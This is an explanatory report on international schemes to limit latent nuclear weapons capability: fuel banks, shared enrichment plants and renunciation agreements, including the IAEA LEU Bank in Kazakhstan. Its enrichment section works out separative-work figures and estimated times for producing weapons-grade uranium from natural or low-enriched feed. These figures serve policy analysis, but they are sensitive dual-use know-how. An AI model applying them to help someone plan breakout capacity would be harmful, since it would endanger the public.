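# Fuel banks, shared enrichment plants and renunciation agreements as ways to limit latent nuclear weapons capability

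## Why a uranium enrichment plant gives a state a weapons option

Fuel banks, shared enrichment plants and renunciation agreements let a country run nuclear power stations without acquiring the means to make material for nuclear weapons. A fuel bank is a reserve of enriched uranium, the raw material of most reactor fuel, or a guarantee of enrichment services. It supplies countries whose normal supplier cuts them off for political reasons. A shared enrichment plant belongs to several countries, and those that built the machinery usually keep how it works secret from the others. Under a renunciation agreement, a country promises not to build an enrichment plant, normally in exchange for reactors, technology or political favour. Governments have proposed such arrangements since 1946.

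A plant that enriches uranium for a power reactor can also enrich it for a bomb with the same machines, using only a small part of its yearly capacity.

### From the mine to the reactor

Uranium ore may hold as little as 0.1% uranium. A mill crushes and leaches the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. About 99.3% of the uranium in it is uranium-238, and only 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily in an ordinary reactor. Some reactors, such as the Canadian Candu design, run on natural uranium, but most need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235. To make that fuel, a conversion plant first turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, and a fabrication plant presses the result into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes. The fuel spends about three years in the reactor,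 after which the operator stores it or sends it for reprocessing.

Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, can also yield weapons material. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons designers want about 90%. A reprocessing plant chops up used fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium that formed in the reactor. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, an industry reference, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 27.6 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing some 280 kg of plutonium and similar heavy elements.

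The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear sites around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), including an allowance for losses in manufacture. The fuel one reactor uses each year contains about thirty significant quantities of plutonium, though nobody can use it without a reprocessing plant. Most proposals of the past two decades deal with enrichment because of the gas centrifuge.

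### The centrifuge

The two isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by 1.27%. In a gas centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride enters a rotor spinning in a vacuum. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a typical rotor is 3 to 5 metres tall and 20 cm across and turns 50,000 to 70,000 times a minute. Molecules carrying uranium-238 collect near the wall, and the lighter ones collect nearer the axis. A temperature difference keeps the gas circulating up and down, so operators can draw slightly enriched gas from one end and slightly depleted gas from the other.

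A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers connect centrifuges into a cascade, a chain of stages in which enriched gas moves to the next stage and depleted gas returns to the previous one. Each stage has many centrifuges running in parallel because each one handles little gas. A centrifuge cascade may need only 10 to 20 stages. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, which pumped the gas through porous membranes, needed some 1,400 stages to reach 3–4% enrichment. It also used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment work, compared with 50 in a modern centrifuge plant. According to one estimate cited by the World Nuclear Association, diffusion plants used 7% of all US electricity at the height of the Cold War.

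Centrifuge plants, unlike diffusion plants, are not hard to hide. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a paper for an international commission on disarmament, reviewed the usual ways of detecting a secret nuclear site (satellite photographs, heat, escaping gases) and concluded that centrifuge plants give off too little for any of them to work at a useful distance. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes the physicist R. Scott Kemp as saying that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fits in a school cafeteria, runs off one diesel generator and makes enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, Kemp estimated that such a plant could cost as little as $20 million.

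Centrifuge plants can also change their output quickly, because they hold little gas at any moment and a cascade soon settles at new concentrations. Glaser describes two ways to go from reactor fuel to weapons material. Operators can feed the plant's own LEU back through the cascade, which takes days to begin. Or they can re-pipe the machines into a narrower, longer cascade, which may take several weeks but is more efficient once running. Both methods use the same centrifuges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* distinguishes a fuel cascade from a weapons cascade by how the machines are connected.

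Studies differ on how hard it is for a state to reach that point. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on once-secret US and British studies to argue that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help. Glaser's timelines of selected programmes are less alarming. They show 15 to 20 years from first research to a working pilot plant, with outside help saving only a few years. The two findings are compatible, since a state may take a long time to succeed without needing foreign help. If Kemp is right, controls on technology alone will eventually fail, and limiting the spread of centrifuges will depend on whether governments want them.

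### Counting the work

The separative work unit, or SWU, measures the effort of enriching uranium on the same scale for reactor fuel and bomb material. It is expressed in kilograms and does not depend on how much electricity a given machine uses. Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, traces it to a wartime paper by the physicist Paul Dirac, which Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs extended in 1942.

Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of product and a mass W of depleted leftovers, the tails. Write f, p and w for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The work is then

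SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where V is the "value function"

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises steeply as either isotope becomes rare. Peierls and Fuchs explained that a separating device pushes on all molecules about equally, but the push separates them only where they differ, and the share of unlike pairs is proportional to x(1 − x). In natural uranium, x(1 − x) is under 1%, so nearly all the effort is wasted. The waste shrinks as the share of uranium-235 rises towards one half, then grows again.

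Now take natural feed (f = 0.00711), tails of 0.3% and reactor fuel of 4.5%. Since no uranium disappears, F/P = (p − w)/(f − w), which gives 10.219 kg of feed and 9.219 kg of tails for every kilogram of product. The values are V(p) = 2.780, V(w) = 5.771 and V(f) = 4.869. So one kilogram of fuel takes

2.780 + 9.219 × 5.771 − 10.219 × 4.869 ≈ 6.23 SWU.

A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of such uranium a year, which takes roughly 125,000 SWU to produce. The World Nuclear Association gives higher figures, about 140,000 SWU in its enrichment overview and 182,000 in its account of the whole fuel cycle, where it assumes 24.3 tonnes of fuel, tails of 0.22% and a reactor running at full power all year.

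Uranium for a bomb is enriched to about 90% uranium-235 (p = 0.9). Each kilogram takes 193 separative work units (SWU), about thirty times as much as a kilogram of reactor fuel, but a bomb needs very little uranium. A significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, which takes roughly 5,400 SWU to produce.

| Product | Feed | Amount of feed | SWU per kg | Total SWU |
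|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes at 4.5% (a year of reactor fuel) | natural uranium | 204 tonnes | 6.23 | about 125,000 |
| 27.8 kg at 90% (one significant quantity) | natural uranium | 6.1 tonnes | 193 | about 5,400 |
| 27.8 kg at 90% (one significant quantity) | LEU at 4.5% | 0.6 tonnes | 60 | about 1,700 |

A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make about 23 significant quantities a year from natural uranium, or one every 16 days. It would have about 0.2% of the world's 2022 enrichment capacity of 61.5 million SWU a year. It would need 1,250 centrifuges if each produced 100 SWU a year, which Bernstein gives as the output of the best modern machines. A plant making one bomb a year would need 54 of them. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, they would draw about 31 kilowatts on average, little enough for the diesel generator Kemp describes.

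The last row of the table matters most for policy. A state that starts from LEU it has already made for its reactor has done more than two-thirds of the work for a bomb, and the same plant needs about five days per significant quantity. The state can go faster by using more LEU. With tails of 2% instead of 0.3%, each weapon takes nearly a tonne of LEU but only about 880 SWU, so four weapons' worth takes around ten days. Glaser similarly estimates four bombs in a little more than a week for a plant of this kind. These figures are ideal, and a real cascade in the middle of being re-piped would do worse, but the order of magnitude is still days or weeks.

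Enriching uranium to weapons grade takes much less work if the starting material is already partly enriched. For each kilogram of uranium-235 in 95% enriched material, with 0.25% tails, Bernstein lists 232 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, 72 from reactor-grade uranium at 4.4%, and 23 from uranium at 19.9%, just under the legal threshold for highly enriched uranium. A state that stockpiles uranium at just under 20% has therefore done nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb, although its material is still classed as low-enriched.

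### Latent capability, hedging and breakout

A state has latent capability, or latency, if it has no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly from technology and materials it holds for civilian purposes. Latency is a matter of degree. To make a weapon from enriched gas, a state has to convert the gas to metal, machine the metal and build the rest of the device around it. If the workshops exist and the state has already tested the other components, the IAEA estimates that going from highly enriched uranium (HEU) compounds to finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, or seven to ten days if the HEU is already metal. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, wrote in 2003 that most experts thought a state with a complete fuel cycle could produce a weapon "within a matter of months".

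Some states acquire this capability as a by-product of a power programme. Others hedge, keeping it deliberately as insurance against a worse future or as something to bargain with. Outsiders find it very hard to tell the two apart because the plant is the same. Glaser argues that an enrichment programme creates a weapons option and may arouse suspicion without proving that anyone intends to use it. Much of the debate since then, including the debate over Iran's programme, has been about this difference between what a plant can do and what its owner wants.

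Breakout is when a state acts on its weapons option by using civilian facilities or material to make enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for a bomb. It can do so secretly, or openly by expelling inspectors and producing the material as fast as it can. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA, 2005), the report of an expert group that ElBaradei appointed in 2004, describes an open breakout in which the host country of a shared plant expels the foreign staff, leaves the treaty that binds it and runs the plant alone. A secret breakout would more likely use a second, hidden plant. A declared programme helps with that too, because it trains the people and builds the workshops that can produce a second set of machines.

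### What the treaty allows and what inspectors can detect

Most of the relevant law is in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspection and accounting, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with the ban on weapons, and commits the advanced nuclear states to help the rest develop it.

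Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment, but Glaser describes national enrichment as an internationally recognised legal right of states without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026), which strongly opposes giving Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, also accepts that Saudi Arabia may lawfully enrich uranium under safeguards. So a state can build a plant, stockpile LEU and come within weeks of having enough material for a bomb without breaking the treaty. Anyone who wants it to stop short of that has to offer or withhold something.

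Safeguards achieve a good deal within those limits. Under the "comprehensive" agreement that the NPT requires, inspectors check a state's records against its nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and take samples. They have a fair chance of noticing if uranium goes missing from a declared plant or if the plant secretly starts making HEU. But these routine inspections cover only places with nuclear material. A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors has none, and a uranium mine is legally treated as having none. Iraq showed how much a state could do elsewhere. Inspectors had missed a weapons programme there whose scale was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Another gap is that the standard agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not ban, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

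The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts it must report on its fuel-cycle research, relevant imports, mines and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors may visit these places, go anywhere on a nuclear site at short notice, take environmental samples over wide areas and ask to see undeclared locations to resolve inconsistencies. Adoption remains voluntary, but by the Arms Control Association's count in September 2026, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, had ratified a protocol. The IAEA will conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

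Even so, the Protocol makes inspectors more likely to find a hidden plant but doesn't guarantee that they will. They need some reason to look in a particular place, such as an odd import, a mine that produces more than its customers receive, or a tip from an intelligence service. Glaser thought in 2009 that the IAEA would have no way of detecting an entire second supply chain, from ore to gas, if a state ran it in secret.

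Neither agreement physically stops a state from making a weapon. Safeguards work by the threat of early discovery, which is useful only if other governments then have time to react. The IAEA's planning figure for turning LEU into finished bomb parts is 3 to 12 months, which looks too long when a running centrifuge plant can do the enrichment in days. A state that leaves the NPT also ends its safeguards agreement under the treaty but keeps the plant.

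### Two assurances, four approaches

This is why many governments have wanted fewer states to own such plants, however well inspectors watch them. But a country with reactors has a legitimate worry, because a power station that costs billions and runs on imported fuel depends on whoever sells that fuel.

ElBaradei's IAEA expert group reduced the problem to two aims, assurance of non-proliferation and assurance of supply. It judged the first by the risks that remain, which are diversion or theft of material, leaks of technology, a parallel secret programme and breakout. The second requires material and services at competitive prices, free of monopolies and political conditions, with a back-up source in case a supplier fails. The group observed that states seldom achieve either aim in full, and that finding an arrangement to satisfy both is harder still. The aims conflict because a state's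 surest source of supply is its own plant, which is also the surest route to latent capability. Keeping every plant in a few hands is the surest way to prevent latency, but it makes everyone else depend on those few.

Governments have tried four ways to address this problem. They can guarantee fuel, so that a country has less reason to build its own plant. This leaves the country's rights intact but works only if it trusts the guarantee. They can share plants, giving customers a stake in the output and perhaps in the management, but no access to the machines. The host country could still seize the plant. Exporters can refuse to sell the technology, which doesn't require the buyer's consent, but this does nothing for the buyer's fuel supply and becomes less effective as more states learn to build centrifuges unaided. Finally, governments can persuade a country to renounce enrichment and reprocessing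 by agreement. This provides the clearest commitment on paper but requires the country to give up activities that Article IV allows.

In practice the four approaches are combined. When the expert group outlined a fuel guarantee backed by the IAEA, it expected that a state would probably have to renounce its own enrichment and reprocessing, and accept the Additional Protocol, to qualify.

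## From the 1946 plans for international ownership to the 2005 IAEA expert report

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, made the earliest and most radical proposal, which was that no country should run an enrichment plant. Most later proposals would restrict countries much less.

### International ownership, 1946–1949

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, announced a committee under Dean Acheson, one of his senior officials, to prepare an American position on atomic energy. Most of the ideas came from a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was also a member. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published that March, warned that if countries ran their own plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to work out whether each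 lawful plant was being used unlawfully. The board thought this far harder than spotting a plant that should not exist. The report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous operations, meaning uranium and thorium mines, refineries, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate isotopes. Nobody would then have to judge a government's intentions, since "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

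Countries would keep the safer work. They could do research, process radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry and, after some years, run power reactors under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with other isotopes so that it would not work in a bomb. It would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff would be the first to learn of new dangers. Its engineers would visit national reactors to give advice, which would also let them see what was happening there.

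Internationally owned plants would still be located in some country, which could seize them. The board proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries so that no government would gain much advantage by taking the ones within its reach.

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier chosen by President Truman, presented the idea to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, he estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He kept the Authority but would let it manage dangerous plants without owning them, and would give it "dominion" over uranium deposits, a deliberately vague word. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, traces the weaker terms for mines to a mining engineer on Baruch's team and to mining executives who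 lobbied him. Baruch also wanted certain punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss how to supervise the ban. He refused to give up the veto. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.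 The talks continued until November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test.

Wu partly blames American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Better diplomacy might not have been enough. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. International ownership therefore failed in about the hardest possible case, between a country that had the bomb and a rival that was building one, so the failure is weak evidence about how such ownership would work among countries with less at stake.

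### Eisenhower's bank of fissile material

By 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to trade away. In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store this "bank of fissionable material", guard it against seizure and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and above all electricity. The donors would keep their plants and most of their stockpiles. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, but thought it a great advantage that the scheme could start without everyone first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system.

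The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its Statute still provides for a bank. Article III allows the agency to act as an intermediary when one member supplies another, and Article IX deals with the supply of materials. Article XII lets the agency require members to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Governments made little use of these powers. In several cases in the 1960s, the United States gave the agency legal title to research reactor fuel, and the agency passed the title to the recipient without ever handling the fuel. Knowledge spread much more freely than material. The IAEA expert group of 2004–05 recalled that *Atoms for Peace* prepared the way for civilian nuclear technology to spread widely, which raised fears about who might misuse it.

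### Studies and committees, 1974–1987

Those fears grew in the 1970s. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in May 1974, and the oil crisis led governments to plan large numbers of reactors. Many governments expected uranium to run short and intended to reprocess used fuel for its plutonium, so for the next decade the debate was mostly about reprocessing and less about enrichment.

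The IAEA's study of regional fuel cycle centres (1975–77) examined whether neighbouring countries could share a reprocessing plant, perhaps by expanding one that a member already had or planned. It estimated that for countries with fairly big nuclear programmes, investment in a regional centre would be 40–60% lower than in national plants, and that for small programmes the cost might fall to a third or less. The study also warned of trouble over technology transfer, security and obstruction by the host country. Nobody built a regional centre, because a fall in the price of uranium ended the idea before any of these problems could. The study had assumed a price of $40 a pound and calculated that even a shared plant would lose money at $30. Three years after the study finished, the price dropped below $30, and for almost a quarter of a century it stayed below half that level in 1975 dollars.

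The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80) was a broader technical review, prompted by worry about the widespread use of plutonium. Its participants looked for a fuel cycle that was inherently harder to misuse and concluded that there wasn't one. They also found that technical measures could not make up for weaknesses in the non-proliferation system. They considered an international fuel bank and a "safety net" in which suppliers would stand in for one another, but they set up neither and thought a smoothly working competitive market was the best assurance of supply.

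In 1978 the US Congress tried to create a fuel bank. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required the president to negotiate the creation of an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, which would provide fuel services and allocate fuel among countries. To benefit, a country without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, build no new enrichment or reprocessing plant under its own control, and place any existing one under international auspices. Congress could not make other governments agree, and the authority was never created. The act also imposed new conditions on exports under existing agreements, which gave customers a reason to doubt American promises of supply.

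Two IAEA committees also failed to reach agreement. One, on international plutonium storage (1978–82), tried to put the Statute's deposit clause into practice but could not reach consensus. The other, the Committee on Assurances of Supply (1980–87), discussed emergency back-up for customers who lost their supplier, along with general principles for nuclear trade. The countries that rejected a piecemeal deal, many of which had no nuclear power programme, wanted the principles settled first, but the committee could not agree on them.

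In 2005, the expert group said that all these efforts had failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a country must promise in order to take part. Countries that wanted plutonium fuel also distrusted those that didn't, fearing that suppliers would cut them off. Then reactor orders slowed in much of the developed world, and with them the spread of the reprocessing plants that had caused the alarm. In the IAEA Bulletin, the group's chairman, Bruno Pellaud, more bluntly blamed a lack of political will. The expert group's explanation is more useful because it identifies the obstacle, which is that strict conditions on a fuel guarantee put off customers, but a guarantee without conditions does little to prevent proliferation.

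### What changed in 2002–2004

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA officials who visited in February 2003 saw centrifuges already in place, and by that autumn Iran had admitted enriching small amounts of uranium without telling the agency. North Korea had meanwhile announced its withdrawal from the NPT, the closest any state had come to an open breakout.

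Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, ran a private network that sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network got around export controls, which were designed on the assumption that only a few governments and their licensed companies sold centrifuge technology. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

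ElBaradei called for multinational control in a speech to the IAEA's General Conference in September 2003 and in an article in *The Economist* the following month. He wanted civilian programmes to use highly enriched uranium and plutonium only under multilateral control, with assured fuel services in return. In March 2004 he told the agency's board that the wide spread of sensitive fuel-cycle technology might be the "Achilles' heel" of the non-proliferation system. By then President George W. Bush had proposed refusing enrichment technology to states without a working plant. ElBaradei asked his expert group to go beyond denying technology and look for arrangements open to all countries, whatever their status under the NPT.

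### The expert report of 2005

The group drew its members from 26 countries, according to the IAEA, and met for four separate weeks between August 2004 and February 2005. The agency published the group's report as Information Circular 640 (INFCIRC/640). The experts set out each option's advantages and drawbacks relative to an ordinary national plant under safeguards. They did not rank the options, and did not all agree that multilateral arrangements were desirable or feasible.

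They sorted the options into three types according to who would own the plants.

| Type | Ownership | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Supply assurances | Existing owners keep their plants | Know-how spreads no further | Customers may not trust the guarantors |
| II. Conversion of national plants | An international body takes over an existing plant | Nobody has to build a new plant, and some plants would come under safeguards for the first time | Existing owners have property rights, and few countries have plants to convert |
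| III. New joint plants | Several countries build and own a plant together | Partners watch each other, and a large plant costs less per unit | Partners may learn the technology, and the market may not need the plant |

Type I had three versions, each with a stronger guarantor than the last. In the first, enrichment companies could promise to serve a customer whose supplier had cut it off, but a private firm's promise might not be credible, and somebody would have to pay for idle capacity. In the second, a consortium of governments could back the promise. In the third, the IAEA could act as guarantor, with suppliers backing its guarantee. This would reassure more customers, although a country seeking fuel would then depend on a board of 35 governments. Suppliers would also have to approve transfers in advance or give up their right to approve each one.

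A "virtual" fuel bank, which relies on suppliers' commitments instead of its own stock, does not disturb the market, but the material would be held in "precisely those countries that are trusted least" by the customers. A bank with a physical stock must choose which form of fuel to store. Uranium hexafluoride stores well and suits many users, but it is also the form that a state can most easily enrich further. Finished fuel assemblies are much harder to misuse, but each fits only a particular reactor.

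Joint ownership (types II and III) required harder choices because reducing one proliferation risk could increase another. The group expected diversion of material to become less likely as staff from more countries helped run a plant, provided they did not collude. But this also gives more people access to the technology, which makes leaks more likely. The risk of theft depends on how well sites are guarded and how many there are, which favours a few large plants. The danger of breakout or of a secret parallel programme comes mainly from putting a plant in a country that does not already have the technology. A declared plant there would help disguise purchases for a secret plant, and its traces of enriched uranium could mask traces from the secret one.

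The safest host is therefore a country that can already enrich, with partners who own shares but have no access to the enrichment technology. The French-based company Eurodif worked that way. At Urenco, the other European precedent, the British, German and Dutch partners shared the technology, and the group thought this arrangement suitable only for countries that had already developed their own. The safer model offers less to a country that wants industrial skills or a say in how the plant is run.

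The report found that the market already met most needs, which weakened its own case for multilateral arrangements. Over two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries, had it converted in three countries, and ordered enrichment from three companies. World demand for enrichment was about 38 million SWU a year in 2004, against a capacity of 50 million. The experts observed that if a fuel bank could raise profits, industry would have set one up already. They still saw a case for insurance, because a supplier state might cut off a customer to gain leverage on matters unrelated to proliferation.

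But the experts listed other reasons for building a national plant besides fear of a cut-off. A country may want to save foreign currency, may have had bad experiences with suppliers, may seek prestige and industrial spin-offs, or may hope to produce more cheaply than its competitors. A supply guarantee deals with the first two. The experts suggested other inducements for countries moved by prestige, and in a separate list they included trade benefits, help with non-nuclear energy and security guarantees. They added that a country that wants a weapons option might turn down even a very lucrative offer.

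The group suggested five approaches, which governments could introduce gradually:

1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts, commercial fuel banks and offers to lease fuel and take it back after use, all with government backing.
2. Create international supply guarantees with the IAEA taking part, for instance as administrator of a fuel bank.
3. Encourage owners to convert existing national plants to multinational ones voluntarily.
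4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management, especially regional ones, for enrichment, reprocessing and the storage or disposal of used fuel.
5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or by continent.

All of this was voluntary. The experts also considered a rule that would allow enrichment and reprocessing only in multilateral plants, and concluded that it would change the bargain in Article IV of the NPT. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept the rule only if it bound all countries, including the nuclear-armed states, and came with further steps towards disarmament.

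The IAEA circulated the report to the NPT review conference of May 2005. Argentina's *Multilateral nuclear fuel cycle arrangements* (2005), a working paper for that meeting, praised the experts' analysis but doubted their European examples. Argentina argued that Urenco and Eurodif had succeeded as businesses, but that most of their members already belonged to the same economic and political organisation and shared a security policy, and some had nuclear weapons. Their record was therefore little evidence of whether a joint plant would restrain countries that distrusted one another. Argentina preferred wider use of the Additional Protocol and firmer action against violators. It had its own enrichment plant to protect, but its objection is fair, because a shared plant would matter most among neighbours that distrust one another.

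## Fuel reserves: the IAEA bank in Kazakhstan and its counterparts

Governments went further with fuel guarantees than with anything else the 2005 expert group suggested. By the end of 2011 Russia, Britain and the United States had each set one up, and the IAEA's Board of Governors had agreed to a reserve that the agency would own. That reserve, the IAEA LEU Bank, has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan since December 2019, and no country is known to have asked for any of it.

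### A private offer and a divided board

In September 2006, before there was a plan for a fuel bank, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, offered the IAEA $50 million towards one. The investor Warren Buffett, who advised NTI, had put up the money. The offer depended on governments adding $100 million and the IAEA's board approving the bank within two years. NTI later extended the deadline three times.

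Governments took two and a half years to meet the financial condition. NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank*, a 2017 fact sheet, lists $49.54 million from the United States in December 2007, $5 million from Norway and $10 million from the United Arab Emirates in 2008, up to €24.4 million (about $32 million) from the European Union in December 2008, and $10 million from Kuwait in March 2009.

Winning over the board took longer because many developing countries suspected that fuel guarantees would lead to demands that they give up enrichment. In June 2009 their representatives on the board rejected even a proposal to work out the bank's details. That November the board approved a separate Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, but eight of its 35 members voted against it.

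On 3 December 2010 the board approved the NTI plan by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, four of the eight countries that had voted against the Angarsk reserve abstained this time (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela), Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. American diplomats had also lobbied hard and allowed more time for discussion. India, which had abstained on Angarsk, voted in favour and said it would like to take part as a supplier.

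The sceptics won considerable concessions in return. The plan the board adopted states that a country's right to fuel from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to build its own fuel cycle. A US State Department official told Horner that this tone resulted from the negotiations. The official said that non-proliferation was Washington's priority, while other governments voted for the bank as an insurance policy.

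### From the vote to the last cylinder

Only Kazakhstan had offered to host the bank. Its proposed site, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Öskemen (Ust-Kamenogorsk), had decades of experience with uranium hexafluoride. Talks on a host agreement then took almost three and a half years, and Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed it on 27 August 2015. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official writing for the Arms Control Association, blamed the delay on both sides' inexperience and the agency's own demands.

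The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) contains the full terms. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it. The plant's staff and Kazakh officials need the Director General's consent to enter the store, except to carry out inspections required by law, do the operator's agreed work or deal with an emergency. The IAEA pays for the uranium and its transport. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating, guards and staff, and charges the IAEA one euro a year for storage.

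The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives a year's notice, so the deadline to prevent the first renewal passed in January 2026. That September, Kazakhstan was still presenting the bank as its contribution to nuclear fuel security, according to *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (Kemelova, 2026), a report from the agency's annual meeting.

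Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. It then bought the uranium by open tender from France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, in the largest purchase it had ever made. Orano's 32 cylinders travelled for more than four weeks, by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Öskemen. They arrived on 17 October 2019, and the IAEA declared the bank operational. Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders arrived on 10 December. According to Jawerth's IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational*, that uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant had enriched it.

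The bank opened thirteen years after Buffett's offer and about five years later than first planned. Donors had pledged $150 million, which the IAEA expected to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. None of the bank's funding comes from the agency's regular budget.

Rauf thought the donors had been careless with the money. The IAEA's external auditor had warned in 2011 that the project carried high risks for the agency. But as far as Rauf could tell from briefings to member states, the secretariat had never given the board the detailed financial plan the board requested in 2010, and had refused to answer questions about the purchase, citing confidentiality. *Issues Associated with IAEA Involvement in Assured Nuclear Fuel Supply Arrangements* (Kessler and Mathews 2008), a study for the US Department of Energy, had objected that an agency that owns uranium has to apply safeguards to its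 own property. The host agreement only partly resolves this. Kazakhstan must treat the store as a separate facility under its own safeguards agreement, but the inspectors still work for the IAEA, which owns the uranium.

### How a country would draw on the bank

If a country with a single 1,000-megawatt reactor lost its supplier of enriched uranium in a dispute unrelated to nuclear weapons, it would first have to look for another source. The IAEA releases uranium from its bank only if "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and the country cannot obtain a replacement on the market, from another government or by any other means.

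The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the new uranium. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest annual safeguards report that the country diverted none of the nuclear material it had declared to the agency. The agency's board must not be considering any question about safeguards in that country.

The Director General decides whether the request meets these conditions and keeps the board informed, but doesn't need its vote. This is the bank's main political attraction, since the board's 35 governments can take a long time to agree. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that a Director General could make the judgement. The paper reviewed an early draft under which the bank would not help with commercial disputes. The agency does not see fuel contracts, and disputes over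 them usually go to three arbitrators, which can take months or years. The IAEA now describes the test as one of exceptional circumstances, which is easier to apply. The Director General still has to establish that nobody else will sell, and only the country making the request is likely to have the evidence.

The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of replacing the uranium it takes. Because that cost rises with the price of uranium, the bank protects countries against suppliers refusing to sell, but not against price rises.

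The plant at Öskemen prepares the cylinders of uranium, and the receiving country takes ownership of them there, along with liability for any accident in transit. A train carries them out through Russia or China. In its 2015 transit agreement, Russia promised not to interfere with, restrict or tax the IAEA's cargo. The cylinders go to a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel, and the receiving country has to find that factory itself.

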